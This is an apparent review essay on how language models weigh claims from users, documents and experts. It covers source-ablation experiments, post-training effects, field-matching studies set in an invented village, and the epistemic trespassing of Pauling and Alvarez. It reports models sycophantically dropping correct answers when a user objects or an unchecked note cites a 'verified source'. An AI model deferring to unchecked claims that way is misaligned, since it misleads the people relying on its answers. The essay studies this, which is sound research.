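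In seven of eight models, the note overturned between 45 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 88 per cent (Grok 4.20) of correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 0.6 per cent of its correct answers. A user who claimed to be an expert had much less influence on several models. For GPT-5.4, the note raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1.

It is reasonable to doubt users who call themselves experts, since anyone can do so. The same doubt applies to the words "verified source", because nothing in the prompt showed that the source existed. "Verified" also implies that somebody has checked the claim, so the note tests more than how the model responds to a source's rank. Gemma 4 gave the wrong answer about 67 per cent of the time when the note cited a verified source, compared with about 13 per cent when it said only that one source suggested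 the answer.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for directions in the models' internal activity. At each layer, a model's activity at a given word is a list of thousands of numbers, which defines a point in a high-dimensional space. The researchers recorded these points for many questions with and without the note, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction that should represent what the note adds. They found a user direction the same way, using prompts with the user's claim.

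To remove a direction, they changed each point h as follows, where v is the direction scaled to length 1:

new h = h − (h · v) × v

The product h · v measures how far the point lies along v. The formula subtracts that much in the direction of v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the product is 3 and the new point is (0, 4).

If deference to sources and agreement with users relied on the same direction, removing the direction found for either behaviour would reduce both equally. The table shows how removal changed the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

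| Model | Direction removed | When a source was wrong | When a user was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction did little to stop any of these models from following a false source. But removing the source direction from OLMo 3.1 reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user direction did, so the two are only partly separate. In OLMo 2, removing a direction for the general assistant role reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from that model.

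The results are surprising because the two directions are almost parallel. In GPT-OSS their cosine similarity is 0.995, where 1 means they are identical. Removing the user direction leaves only about a tenth of the source direction's length, yet most of the deference to sources remains. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part represents that somebody has endorsed an answer, while the small remainder depends on who endorsed it. They haven't isolated the two parts, and they treat this as an interpretation.

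A second method supports the distinction. The prompts introduced the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same false claim. Without changing the text, the researchers shifted the model's activity on those words from the source pattern towards the user pattern. This closed 55 to 61 per cent of the gap between the two speakers' influence, and the opposite shift made the user more persuasive.

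Training a model not to flatter its users may leave it just as likely to accept a false document labeled as verified.

### How post-training shifts trust towards documents

Post-training may even increase that willingness. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models common-sense and arithmetic questions with a claim about the answer, worded the same whether it came from a user or a document. For GPT-4o mini on the common-sense questions, a correct claim from a user multiplied the odds of a right answer by 12.1, and one from a document multiplied them by 18.4. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 0.66, and a ratio below 1 means the document has more influence.

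The ratio was below 1, meaning that the model favoured documents over users, in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues also compared Llama and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the kind of comparison Guan recommended for finding out where a model's trust comes from. After post-training, the average ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.84 for Qwen3 and from 1.19 to 0.85 for Llama, so the Llama models went from favouring users to favouring documents.

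Li and colleagues think post-training objectives may favour authoritative sources, but the comparison can't identify which part of post-training caused the shift. The preference nearly disappeared when another model rewrote the claims to suit each question's context, with an average ratio of 0.97 on the common-sense questions and 0.99 on arithmetic. A label may therefore count for less when the accompanying text is persuasive.

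Favouring documents did not make the models good at telling correct claims from false ones. Depending on the dataset and source, models that had been wrong accepted a correct claim 78 to 90 per cent of the time on average, while models that had been right kept their answer against a false claim only 31 to 41 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, false and conflicting claims made models more likely to keep correct answers but less likely to accept corrections. Qwen3-8B kept 67 per cent of its correct answers against false claims, up from 18 per cent, but its acceptance of useful corrections fell from 92 to 65 per cent.

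### One authority signal for every subject?

Kumar and Chopra also fitted a broader authority direction, using notes that endorsed right answers as well as wrong ones. Removing it from Qwen3.5 reduced the share of wrong answers under a false note from 42.7 to 5.2 per cent on trivia. Removing the same direction, without refitting it, reduced the share from 57.3 to 4.5 per cent on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. The effect was smaller in GPT-OSS and the OLMo models, and almost absent in Gemma 4.

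*Who Endorsed It?* reports a similar result with a direction derived from writing style. The researchers compared correct answers in an expert's style with correct answers in a beginner's style, without mentioning anyone's title. When a physician endorsed a wrong medical answer, subtracting this direction brought accuracy back towards its unaided level. Sounding like an expert and having an expert's title therefore seem to affect the model partly through the same internal signal. The direction may have little to do with any particular field, since the paper's sample pair for medicine is about neural networks.

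A signal this general would be a poor basis for judging the physician. If it responded only to rank and confident language, and the rest of the model weighted a source's claims in proportion to it, the physician would influence the answer about the house sale as much as the answer about the antibiotic. Removing the signal wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also remove the physician's useful influence on questions about drugs. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether models still benefit from correct sources after the signal is removed.

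But a general signal doesn't rule out sensitivity to field. A model could compare the profession with the question and produce a strong authority signal only when they match. Researchers could check this by measuring the signal when a physician and a lawyer each endorse answers about drugs and about contracts. As with the crossed tags proposed earlier, if the signal depends on the field, it would be stronger for the physician on drugs and for the lawyer on contracts.

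The model might also handle competence without a direction shared across questions. According to Kumar and Chopra, earlier work on medical questions by Joswin and colleagues found that an authority direction averaged over many questions had little effect, while question-specific changes in activity reproduced many of the altered answers. Such changes could in principle depend on the subject. Deference in Gemma 4 also seems not to depend much on the authority direction, which tracked how strongly the note was worded, because removing it barely changed what the model said.

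Neither experiment on authority directions varied the source's field independently of the question's, and Kumar and Chopra's "verified source" had no profession at all.

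## Whether trust stops at the edge of a speaker's field

Having doctors and lawyers each endorse both medical and legal claims, as suggested earlier, would separate the match effect from deference to any respected professional. The invented figures below are gains in credence, the number of percentage points by which a model's probability for a claim rises when the speaker endorses it.

| Speaker | Medical claims | Legal claims |
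|---|---|---|
| Doctor | +30 | +20 |
| Lawyer | +18 | +28 |

The match effect is the average gain inside the speakers' own fields minus the average gain outside them:

match effect = (30 + 28) / 2 − (20 + 18) / 2 = 29 − 19 = 10 points

An expert has less influence on this model outside their field, but about two-thirds of that influence (19 points of 29) remains even when the subject is completely different. A listener who knew the accuracy figures in the opening table would give the doctor's claims about contracts no extra weight.

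A model may be easier to influence on some subjects than on others, and crossing the fields also cancels out those differences. In Tang and Lin's experiment, describing the other assistant as a specialist made Claude Sonnet 4 change its answers 2.6 percentage points more often overall, but 2.5 points less often without the legal questions.

Even the 19 points may not all be deference, because mentioning an answer can make a model more likely to choose it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses two controls that would help separate the two effects. In one, the prompt only mentions that an option is on the list. In the other, the user says they picked it at random.

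No published experiment seems to cross doctors and lawyers in this way. *Who Endorsed It?* varied rank within each field, and the crossed tags proposed earlier would test training rather than prompts. The closest substitutes are three studies by Guan, which compare scientific or natural claims with spiritual ones.

### A physicist and a spiritual leader

Guan's first study used materials from Hoogeveen and colleagues, who had asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate obscure New-Age statements. The statements are meaningless (one calls the cosmos "an interface between faith and empathy"), and each was attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. Guan's 301 participants found the physicist more credible, rating the physicist 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69 on a seven-point scale.

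Six models then rated the same statements, once as themselves and once in the role of each of the 301 participants, whose country and religious views the prompt described. Guan also rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, replacing the cosmos with the vacuum and "faith and empathy" with "entropy and symmetry". The table shows the physicist's average rating minus the spiritual leader's.

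| Model | New-Age wording, as itself | Physics wording, as itself | New-Age wording, playing a participant | Physics wording, playing a participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.02 | +0.97 | −0.33 | +1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.53 | 0.00 | −0.32 | +0.64 |
| GPT-5 | −0.92 | +0.36 | −0.84 | +0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.09 | +1.02 | −0.02 | +0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −4.60 | +0.53 | −0.05 | +1.30 |
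| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.92 | −0.46 | −0.42 | +1.61 |

On the New-Age wording, the models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of twelve cases and nearly tied the two speakers in the other two. People did the opposite. On the physics wording, the models favoured the physicist in ten cases. Most of this change came from the spiritual leader's rating, which dropped by 0.40 to 4.60 points, while the physicist's rose by at most 0.89.

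Since each speaker appeared with each kind of wording, the figures yield a match effect:

match effect = (difference with physics wording − difference with New-Age wording) / 2

For Haiku answering as itself, the effect is (0.97 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1 point on the seven-point scale. It is positive in all twelve cases, ranging from 0.26 to 2.57, so the models do not have a single credibility score for each kind of speaker. But Guan never showed the statements without a speaker, so we can't tell from the study how much credibility either speaker added in general.

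It also can't show that people lack a match effect. People may defer to scientists on everything, and even more on physics, but nobody has collected human ratings of the physics versions.

The bigger problem is that the statements are meaningless, so neither speaker could be right about them. Asked how "credible" a statement is, a model may be rating how likely the speaker is to say it, and a spiritual leader is more likely than a physicist to talk about faith and empathy. There were also only two statements of each kind, and asking about them hundreds of times adds little information. The most extreme result, Qwen's −4.60, arose because the model gave the physicist's two New-Age statements the lowest possible rating every time.

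### An expert who cannot explain

The second study tested whether models apply different standards of explanation to different fields. It used beliefs that people in a study by Davoodi and Lombrozo held without knowing how or why those beliefs were true. Each participant, or a model playing that participant, first rated their confidence in the belief from 1 to 7. They then imagined a trusted expert in the field who shared the belief and, when asked for the mechanism, replied either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery". The table shows how much their confidence changed.

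| Belief | Expert's reply | People | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | "It's unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Religious | "It's a mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Scientific | "It's unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Scientific | "It's a mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

People lost confidence in both scientific and religious beliefs, and the expert's choice of words made little difference. In the models, "mystery" lowered confidence in scientific beliefs more than "unknown" did, but it barely lowered confidence in religious ones. Guan calculated the effect of using "mystery" instead of "unknown" on each kind of belief, then subtracted the effect on religious beliefs from the effect on scientific ones. The result was between −0.40 and −0.94 for the models. For people it was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Asking three of the models for their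 confidence a second time, with no expert, barely changed it.

The models also exaggerated people's attitudes towards the expert's reply. Three of them rated how far the reply threatened or devalued the belief and its field. They rated "mystery" as more threatening than "unknown" particularly for science, where the gap was 1.17 to 3.17 points larger than for religion. In people's ratings, it was 0.30 points larger.

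The contrast between the two fields was weaker when the models answered as themselves, but their ratings of religious beliefs started at only 2.10 to 3.38 points, near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall.

The expert in this study always spoke within the right field, so the study doesn't measure the effect of matching the speaker's field to the question. It does suggest that a model may respond differently to the same words from a well-matched expert depending on the subject. An experiment with doctors and lawyers would have to separate these differences from the effect of the speaker's field.

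### How far a record of river forecasts carries

The third study used no job titles. Its prompts described Harrow, the village mentioned earlier, where Oren and Teo each forecast the state of the river for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times, and Guan switched which name had the better record. The models then judged explanations of eight local events. Each event had a natural explanation and a spiritual one. For example, the summer fever starts either in the goat pens or with the spirits of the burial ground.

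For each claim, Guan compared the model's credence when the better forecaster endorsed it with its credence when the weaker one did:

source contrast = credence with better forecaster − credence with weaker forecaster

The gains in the doctor-and-lawyer example come from comparing an endorsement with none. Here both claims have an endorser, so any boost from endorsement alone cancels out, leaving only the effect of the better record.

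| Model | Contrast on new river forecasts | Contrast on natural causes | Contrast on spiritual causes | Credence in spiritual causes with no endorser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

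Five models used a speaker's record on the river to judge claims about natural causes in events involving fevers, orchards and cracked bells, but hardly used it to judge claims about spirits. The result doesn't depend on a single event, since leaving out any one of the eight pairs still gave those five models a gap of at least 13.6 points between natural and spiritual causes. But eight pairs from one invented village are a small sample of natural and spiritual claims.

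Llama is the exception. It used the record for new forecasts and, like the other models, nearly always chose the better forecaster when asked whom to consult. But its contrast was −1.4 on further claims about the river itself, such as whether the ford was deeper before the villagers built the bridge. The other five models had contrasts of 12.8 to 25.1 on these claims. Llama therefore seems to apply the record only to the exact task it covers. That could be a failure to generalise, or it could be sensible, since someone can predict next Sunday's water level without knowing any local history.

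In DeepSeek, the better river forecaster had 31.5 points more influence than the weaker one on religious claims about the world outside the village, such as whether God answers prayer or whether there is an afterlife. The difference was 10.7 points in GPT-5 and close to zero in the other four models. These claims started at 27 to 45 points with no endorser, which left plenty of room for an effect, but in most models trust in the forecaster did not extend to them.

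### Claims that start near zero

Most of the models thought the village's spiritual explanations were almost certainly false before anyone endorsed them. This creates a floor problem, because a change in a very low probability looks small in points even when it is large in proportion. Suppose that the better forecaster's word triples the odds of a claim compared with the weaker forecaster's, whatever the subject:

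| Credence with weaker forecaster | Credence with better forecaster | Source contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67 | 27 |
| 5 | 14 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |

A model that treated the record as equally relevant to goat pens and ghosts could therefore still show a contrast of 27 points for goat pens and 2 for ghosts. Guan repeated the comparison on a logarithmic scale, where tripling the odds counts the same from any starting point, and the contrast was still larger for natural causes in all six models. But the conversion treated any credence below 2 as 2, so it could hide real changes in models like Qwen and Llama, whose credence in unendorsed spiritual causes was very close to zero.

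A second version of the experiment was designed to raise the baseline score for spiritual explanations. The prompt told the model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that, as everyone there knows, the river, the mill and the burial ground have their own spirits. Without an endorser, spiritual explanations now scored between 26 and 63 points.

| Model | Natural causes, no endorser | Spiritual causes, no endorser | Contrast on natural causes | Contrast on spiritual causes |
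|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 42.9 | 31.6 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.2 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.7 | 62.8 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

The gap between natural and spiritual causes stayed large for Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, so the floor can't be the main explanation for those models. DeepSeek's gap shrank but kept the same direction. Qwen's disappeared, which suggests that the floor had produced it. Llama still made little use of the record on either kind of claim, so it provides no evidence about this boundary.

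The villager prompt both stipulates that spirits exist and asks the model to play someone who believes in them, so a model might be acting out how a villager would talk without working out what the record is evidence for. Oddly, Haiku lowered its credence in spiritual claims in this version whenever either forecaster endorsed them. Sonnet answered each prompt five times, but the other models answered only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

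### When the forecaster credits a spirit

Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success, while keeping his record the same. In one version he said he read a marked post in the water every morning, and in another he said he relied on what the river spirit showed him. If models gave extra weight to whoever seemed best placed to know, the second explanation might have led them to trust him more about spirits.

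In the original version of the village, crediting the spirit instead of the post made the speaker less credible about nearly everything. The contrast on natural causes fell in all six models, by about 5 to 18 points. The contrast on spiritual causes fell in five models and rose by 1.1 points in Qwen.

A summary figure can conceal this. To test whether the spirit shifted trust towards spiritual claims, Guan calculated:

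shift = (spiritual contrast − natural contrast, with the spirit) − (spiritual contrast − natural contrast, with the post)

For Sonnet, the shift is (−4.0 − 7.9) − (0.5 − 22.9), or +10.5. It resembles a match effect only because, when the forecaster credited a spirit, Sonnet's trust in him fell less on spirits (from 0.5 to −4.0) than on natural causes (from 22.9 to 7.9). Similarly, in an experiment with doctors and lawyers, a match effect of 10 points could mean that a model trusts experts more inside their field or less outside it. Telling these apart would require measuring each gain separately against a version with no speaker.

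Some models may distrust any method that can't be checked. Haiku's and Qwen's contrasts on natural causes were slightly lower when the forecaster credited an "intuitive sense" of the river than when the forecaster credited the spirit. In Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, intuition lowered the contrast less than the spirit did, so the mention of a spirit seems to have lowered it further.

Only Sonnet clearly gave the spirit-guided forecaster more authority about spirits. When it played a villager, its contrast on spiritual causes rose from 3.0 with the post to 14.4 with the spirit, and it rose for all eight events. The starting credences were similar in the two conditions, so a floor effect can't explain the increase.

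### How children limit a specialist's authority

The village study follows methods that developmental psychologists use to test whom children trust. According to Guan's summary, Koenig and colleagues found that preschoolers prefer to learn new words from people who have named familiar objects correctly, and Pasquini and colleagues found that four-year-olds track which of two speakers has been right more often. Children this young can therefore use a speaker's record much as the models used the river log.

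Children also consider what kind of knowledge a speaker's record shows. Landrum and Mills found that children expect a specialist's knowledge to be limited to the specialty, and Einav and Robinson found that four-year-olds favour someone who was accurate unaided over someone who needed help. Lane and Harris found that children weigh an informant's credentials against how plausible the claim already seemed, much as a Bayesian listener would.

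Koenig and Jaswal found that children extend a person's expertise only narrowly, but tend to assume that someone who is incompetent at one thing is incompetent at others. The models' response to the river spirit resembles the second tendency, since one doubtful remark about method reduced the forecaster's influence on questions about livestock and buildings. That assumption would be a mistake in the opening example, because a contract lawyer who knows nothing about antibiotics is no worse a guide to contracts.

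On the first half, most of the models look less restrained than children. Five of them treated skill at predicting water levels as a good reason to believe someone about the origin of a fever. But nobody has given children the Harrow task, and in many studies with children the informants had a record of naming objects, which has a clear right answer. The resemblance is a useful source of hypotheses, but it doesn't show that models and children reason the same way.

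### Professions that do or don't fit the question

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, paired real professions with real questions to study what a model represents about a user, not whether it believes the user's claims. They had GPT-5 write 100 work-related questions for each of 20 common occupations. To each question they added a sentence such as "For reference, I am a developer", naming either the matching profession or one of three drawn at random from unrelated fields.

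They then measured how strongly the model's internal activity pointed in an "expertise" direction. They had found it by comparing sentences that claim expertise, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", with sentences that admit inexperience, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". None of these sentences mentioned a profession. In three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, the matching profession scored higher than the unrelated ones for nearly every occupation.

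This is close to the test suggested earlier for authority signals. A signal derived from general statements of expertise became stronger when the profession suited the question, so a signal shared by all subjects can still depend on the match between profession and question. Strengthening the signal also made the two larger models write at a higher reading level and, in a separate hiring task, raised Gemma 2 2B's acceptance rate for job candidates from 50 to 75 per cent.

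However, the score doesn't measure competence alone, because it also varied with a user's race and income, which have no bearing on whether a developer understands code. The users also only asked questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would give more weight to claims from an expert in the relevant field.

Two other papers differ on whether stated expertise matters at all, and the speaker's field may be part of the reason. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had users with different levels of expertise state wrong answers to MMLU questions. When the user spoke in the first person, as in "I am a professor and I believe", the user's level of expertise changed the agreement rate by less than 5 percentage points in six of seven models. Wang and colleagues concluded that models respond to the opinion but not to the authority behind it.

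In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found the opposite with medical titles on medical questions. They argue that Wang and colleagues weakened the effect by pairing expertise with questions at random, so that a novice in statistics might answer a question about quantum computing. If so, the two papers together would suggest that matching a speaker's expertise to the question has a large effect.

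The comparison is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether the expertise described in their prompts had to match the question. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Joswin and colleagues used recognised titles instead of descriptions of skill, put the endorsement after the question and attributed it to a third person.

The last of these differences matters on its own. When Wang and colleagues rewrote their prompts in the third person, expertise did have an effect:

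| Model | Agreed with a beginner | Agreed with an advanced expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 77.0% | 70.6% |

If Joswin and colleagues are right that the fields were mismatched, the first four rows show that expertise in one subject increased a speaker's influence on questions about another subject by 6 to 11 points. That would be evidence of general deference, the part of an expert's influence that should disappear outside their field. If the fields did match, their explanation for the disagreement fails.

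### Relevance, matching words or a habit from training

Guan's results could have at least three explanations. The models might evaluate whether a speaker's experience is relevant to a claim. They might match the claim's vocabulary to the kind of person who usually uses it. Or they might have learned in post-training to treat religion and science differently.

Word matching explains the results for the physicist and the spiritual leader well. The sentences contain nothing that experience could help someone judge, and changing a few nouns reversed most of the preferences. Word matching explains the village results much less well. Oren and Teo have the same role and use the same words, so only the log can explain why a model prefers one of them on the goat pens. A forecaster guided by a river spirit also shares vocabulary with claims about spirits, but this gained him almost no trust in the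 original version.

The idea that models judge relevance explains the village results better, particularly for Sonnet, which gave the spirit-guided forecaster more authority about spirits only in a world where spirits exist. In such a world, a man who got 18 out of 20 forecasts right with a spirit's help should be worth asking about spirits, but Haiku, GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave him no more credit on the subject than a man who read a post. They may have doubted his story, which came with no evidence. The clearest positive evidence that models adjust trust to what a record is about comes from one model in one version of the study.

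The third explanation is that training an assistant to be respectful about faith might lead it to accept "mystery" as a normal thing for a religious expert to say. But the models gave religious beliefs low ratings when they answered as themselves, so they can't have learned a general reluctance to doubt religion. It is equally plausible that they learned to accept "mystery" during pretraining, because religious writing often treats mystery as meaningful, while scientific writing treats it as a gap to fill.

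Yao and colleagues have made the comparison that Guan recommends, between models before and after post-training, though only for sources in general. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from the base model, which has had only pretraining, to the finished assistant. They measured how far a suggestion moves a model separately from how firmly the model held its answer:

lead = log(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

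push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80 per cent and another option 10 per cent, and a suggestion changes these to 60 and 30. The ratio falls from 8 to 2, so the push is log 4, although the model's answer stays the same. This measure would also suit the doctor-and-lawyer experiment, because it gives equal weight to equal proportional changes in the odds and so largely avoids the floor problem.

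Every base model ranked sources by influence in the same order as the assistants built from it. For example, a professor shifted their answers more than a source with a poor record did. Post-training changed how much sources differed in influence and made models' answers harder to change. A model can therefore follow experts less often after post-training even though their statements push it just as hard.

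Post-training does change some related behaviour. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answer, while every post-trained version gave it up more readily than its base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that help Llama 3.1 8B agree with a user's opinion. The ten early heads with the strongest effect in the post-trained model had more than twice the effect of the same heads in the base model. This exaggerates the difference, because the heads were chosen for being strongest after training, and the experiment concerned users' opinions, not their expertise.

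The ranking of sources therefore seems to come from pretraining, with later training adjusting its strength. It is an open question whether the boundaries between fields also come from pretraining. In Yao and colleagues' main prompts, the professor "specializes in this topic", whatever the topic is. Replacing that phrase with a named field would let the experiment pair each field with each topic, and measure the effect of a match on the same questions before and after post-training.

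Guan also tried to find the cause inside two smaller open models by adjusting a direction that earlier work had linked to claims of consciousness and to supernatural belief. The attempt failed because the direction wasn't specific enough. In Qwen3.5-9B, adjusting it raised the model's ratings of whether it has feelings and whether it holds a passport by almost the same amount.

Guan proposes a next step in which one villager has a record of correct predictions about natural causes, another has a record of correct predictions about spiritual causes, and both endorse the same claims. This would be a crossed test that uses records instead of professions, and matching words to roles couldn't easily explain a positive result.

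When speakers are identified by profession, the choice of questions could show whether a model judges relevance or only matches vocabulary. The test could include a legal question full of medical words, such as whether a hospital can stop a departing cardiologist from practising nearby, and a medical question in a legal setting, such as how long a sedative stays detectable in a court-ordered blood sample. A model that matches words to roles would tend to trust the doctor on the first question and the lawyer on the second, while a model that judges relevance would do the reverse.

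## Truthful answers when authorities speak outside their field

The American chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and later told the public that large doses of vitamin C could prevent colds and treat cancer. Pauling gave reasons for his claims, unlike most of the speakers in the experiments so far, who were invented. Researchers have since tested those claims, so a truthful answer about vitamin C has to consider the evidence as well as Pauling's credentials.

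Pauling had some real evidence on colds. According to *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine*, a paper sympathetic to him, he pooled four placebo-controlled trials in 1971 and calculated that chance alone would very rarely produce such a large drop in the number of colds (p = 0.0014). Douglas and Hemilä (2005), in *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold*, report that a trial with children at a ski school particularly impressed him. Many more trials followed. The table shows the combined results from *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, a 2013 review by Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in summarising medical evidence.

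| Use of vitamin C | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, general public | 10,708 people | Risk of catching a cold 3% lower (range 0 to 6%) |
| Daily, under extreme physical stress | 598 runners, skiers and soldiers | Risk 52% lower (range 36 to 65%) |
| Daily, effect on length of colds | 9,745 colds | 8% shorter in adults, 14% in children |
| Only after a cold begins | 3,249 colds | No consistent effect |

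Pauling was therefore wrong that vitamin C prevents colds in most people, but right that it has some effect. The ski-school trial resembles the trials in the second row, so its result probably didn't apply to most of his readers.

His claim about cancer grew out of work with Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon. In 1976 they reported that 100 terminal patients who received vitamin C survived an average of 300 days longer than 1,000 matched patients from the same hospital. Two randomized, placebo-controlled trials then found no benefit, according to the US National Cancer Institute's *Intravenous Vitamin C (PDQ®)*. But patients in those trials took the vitamin only by mouth, whereas Cameron had also given it intravenously, which can produce blood concentrations more than 60 times as high. Later studies of intravenous vitamin C look promising but have weak designs, and Stebbing (2026), a professor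 of biomedical sciences, still considers the treatment experimental.

### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing*, by the philosopher Ballantyne (2019), uses Pauling as its leading example. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement on questions in another without the competence to do so. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer them reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser may lack the evidence, the skill, or both. Ballantyne thinks it is usually fine to look into another field's questions, but problematic to answer them confidently.

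Experts who realise they are speaking outside their field have a reason to lower their confidence. That reason concerns how they formed the belief and doesn't bear directly on whether it is true. A listener can draw the same distinction. Pauling's word should carry less weight on medicine than on chemistry, because he is less likely to be right. The result of a placebo-controlled trial is the same whoever cites it, although an outsider may be more likely to misread it or to overlook trials with conflicting results.

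Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer: the other field has no relevant evidence or skills, the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, or skills from one field work in the other. He accepts the first for astrology but thinks all three usually fail. Against the third, he cites research showing that skills transfer badly. In one study, Brazilian children who could do the arithmetic for selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school.

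Skills can transfer to neighbouring subjects, though. In another study he describes, historians and high school students tried to explain a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods did better than the students. This suggests that trust in a speaker should decrease with distance from their field instead of dropping to zero just outside it.

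Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, makes the stronger claim that experts do worse than novices when a neighbouring field uses familiar vocabulary but has different causes at work, because they confidently apply the wrong model. The paper presents no new data, and the study of historians suggests the opposite. Even if Mars is right, these experts may still do better than chance, and so deserve some trust.

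### An outsider who was right

The physicist Luis Alvarez, also a Nobel laureate, began studying the extinction of the dinosaurs through his son Walter, a geologist. Walter had collected samples near Gubbio in Italy, where a thin layer of clay marks the time of the extinction, about 66 million years ago. According to Berkeley Lab (2010), Luis wanted to know how long the clay had taken to form and suggested that two nuclear chemists, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, analyse it. They found that it contained about 600 times as much iridium as the surrounding limestone. Iridium is extremely rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, and in 1980 the four proposed that an asteroid impact had caused the extinction.

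White (2021), in *Origins of the asteroid-impact hypothesis*, remembers conferences where people ridiculed the team because a physicist had intruded on "geologists' turf". Other critics had better arguments. Enormous volcanic eruptions in India might also have caused the extinction, and, according to Linda Hall Library's *Walter Alvarez*, nobody had found the crater that such an asteroid should have left. But researchers found the iridium at dozens of other sites, along with quartz altered in a way that only a violent impact could explain. In 1991 they identified a 180-kilometre-wide crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico. A panel of 41 experts reviewed the evidence in 2010 and concluded that the impact had caused the extinction.

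The main difference between Alvarez and Pauling is what other researchers found when they checked their claims. It would have been hard to tell the two apart by reputation, since both had Nobel Prizes. Physics World's *Life beyond the Nobel* suggests that Alvarez's earlier achievements may have given him the credibility to lead the project. Ballantyne recommends working with experts from the other field, which he compares to obtaining a right of way across someone's land. Both men did this, Alvarez with a geologist and Pauling with a surgeon.

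The truthful answer about what killed the dinosaurs therefore changed over time. In 1980, the impact was a serious hypothesis with striking chemical evidence, many sceptics and no known crater. By 2010, it could be described as the accepted explanation. A model would have been wrong to ignore physicists on the subject of dinosaurs at either date.

Neither case shows how often outsiders are right, because both are famous for how they turned out. The Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* makes a related complaint that Ballantyne discusses the harm trespassers do but not whether they also bring systematic benefits.

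### Choosing between experts

People who can't assess the evidence themselves still have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things they can consider: the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree, credentials and other experts' appraisals, signs of bias, and past accuracy.

A layperson who can't check a technical argument can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't. That is some evidence of greater expertise, although a practised debater can give the same impression. Financial interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study which found that 38 per cent of non-profit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. According to Ballantyne, makers of vitamin C tablets funded Pauling's public campaign.

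Goldman thinks past accuracy may be the best guide. A layperson in 2000 couldn't work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. Someone whose predictions repeatedly come true must know something. But the record has to come from the right field, and Pauling's successes were in chemistry.

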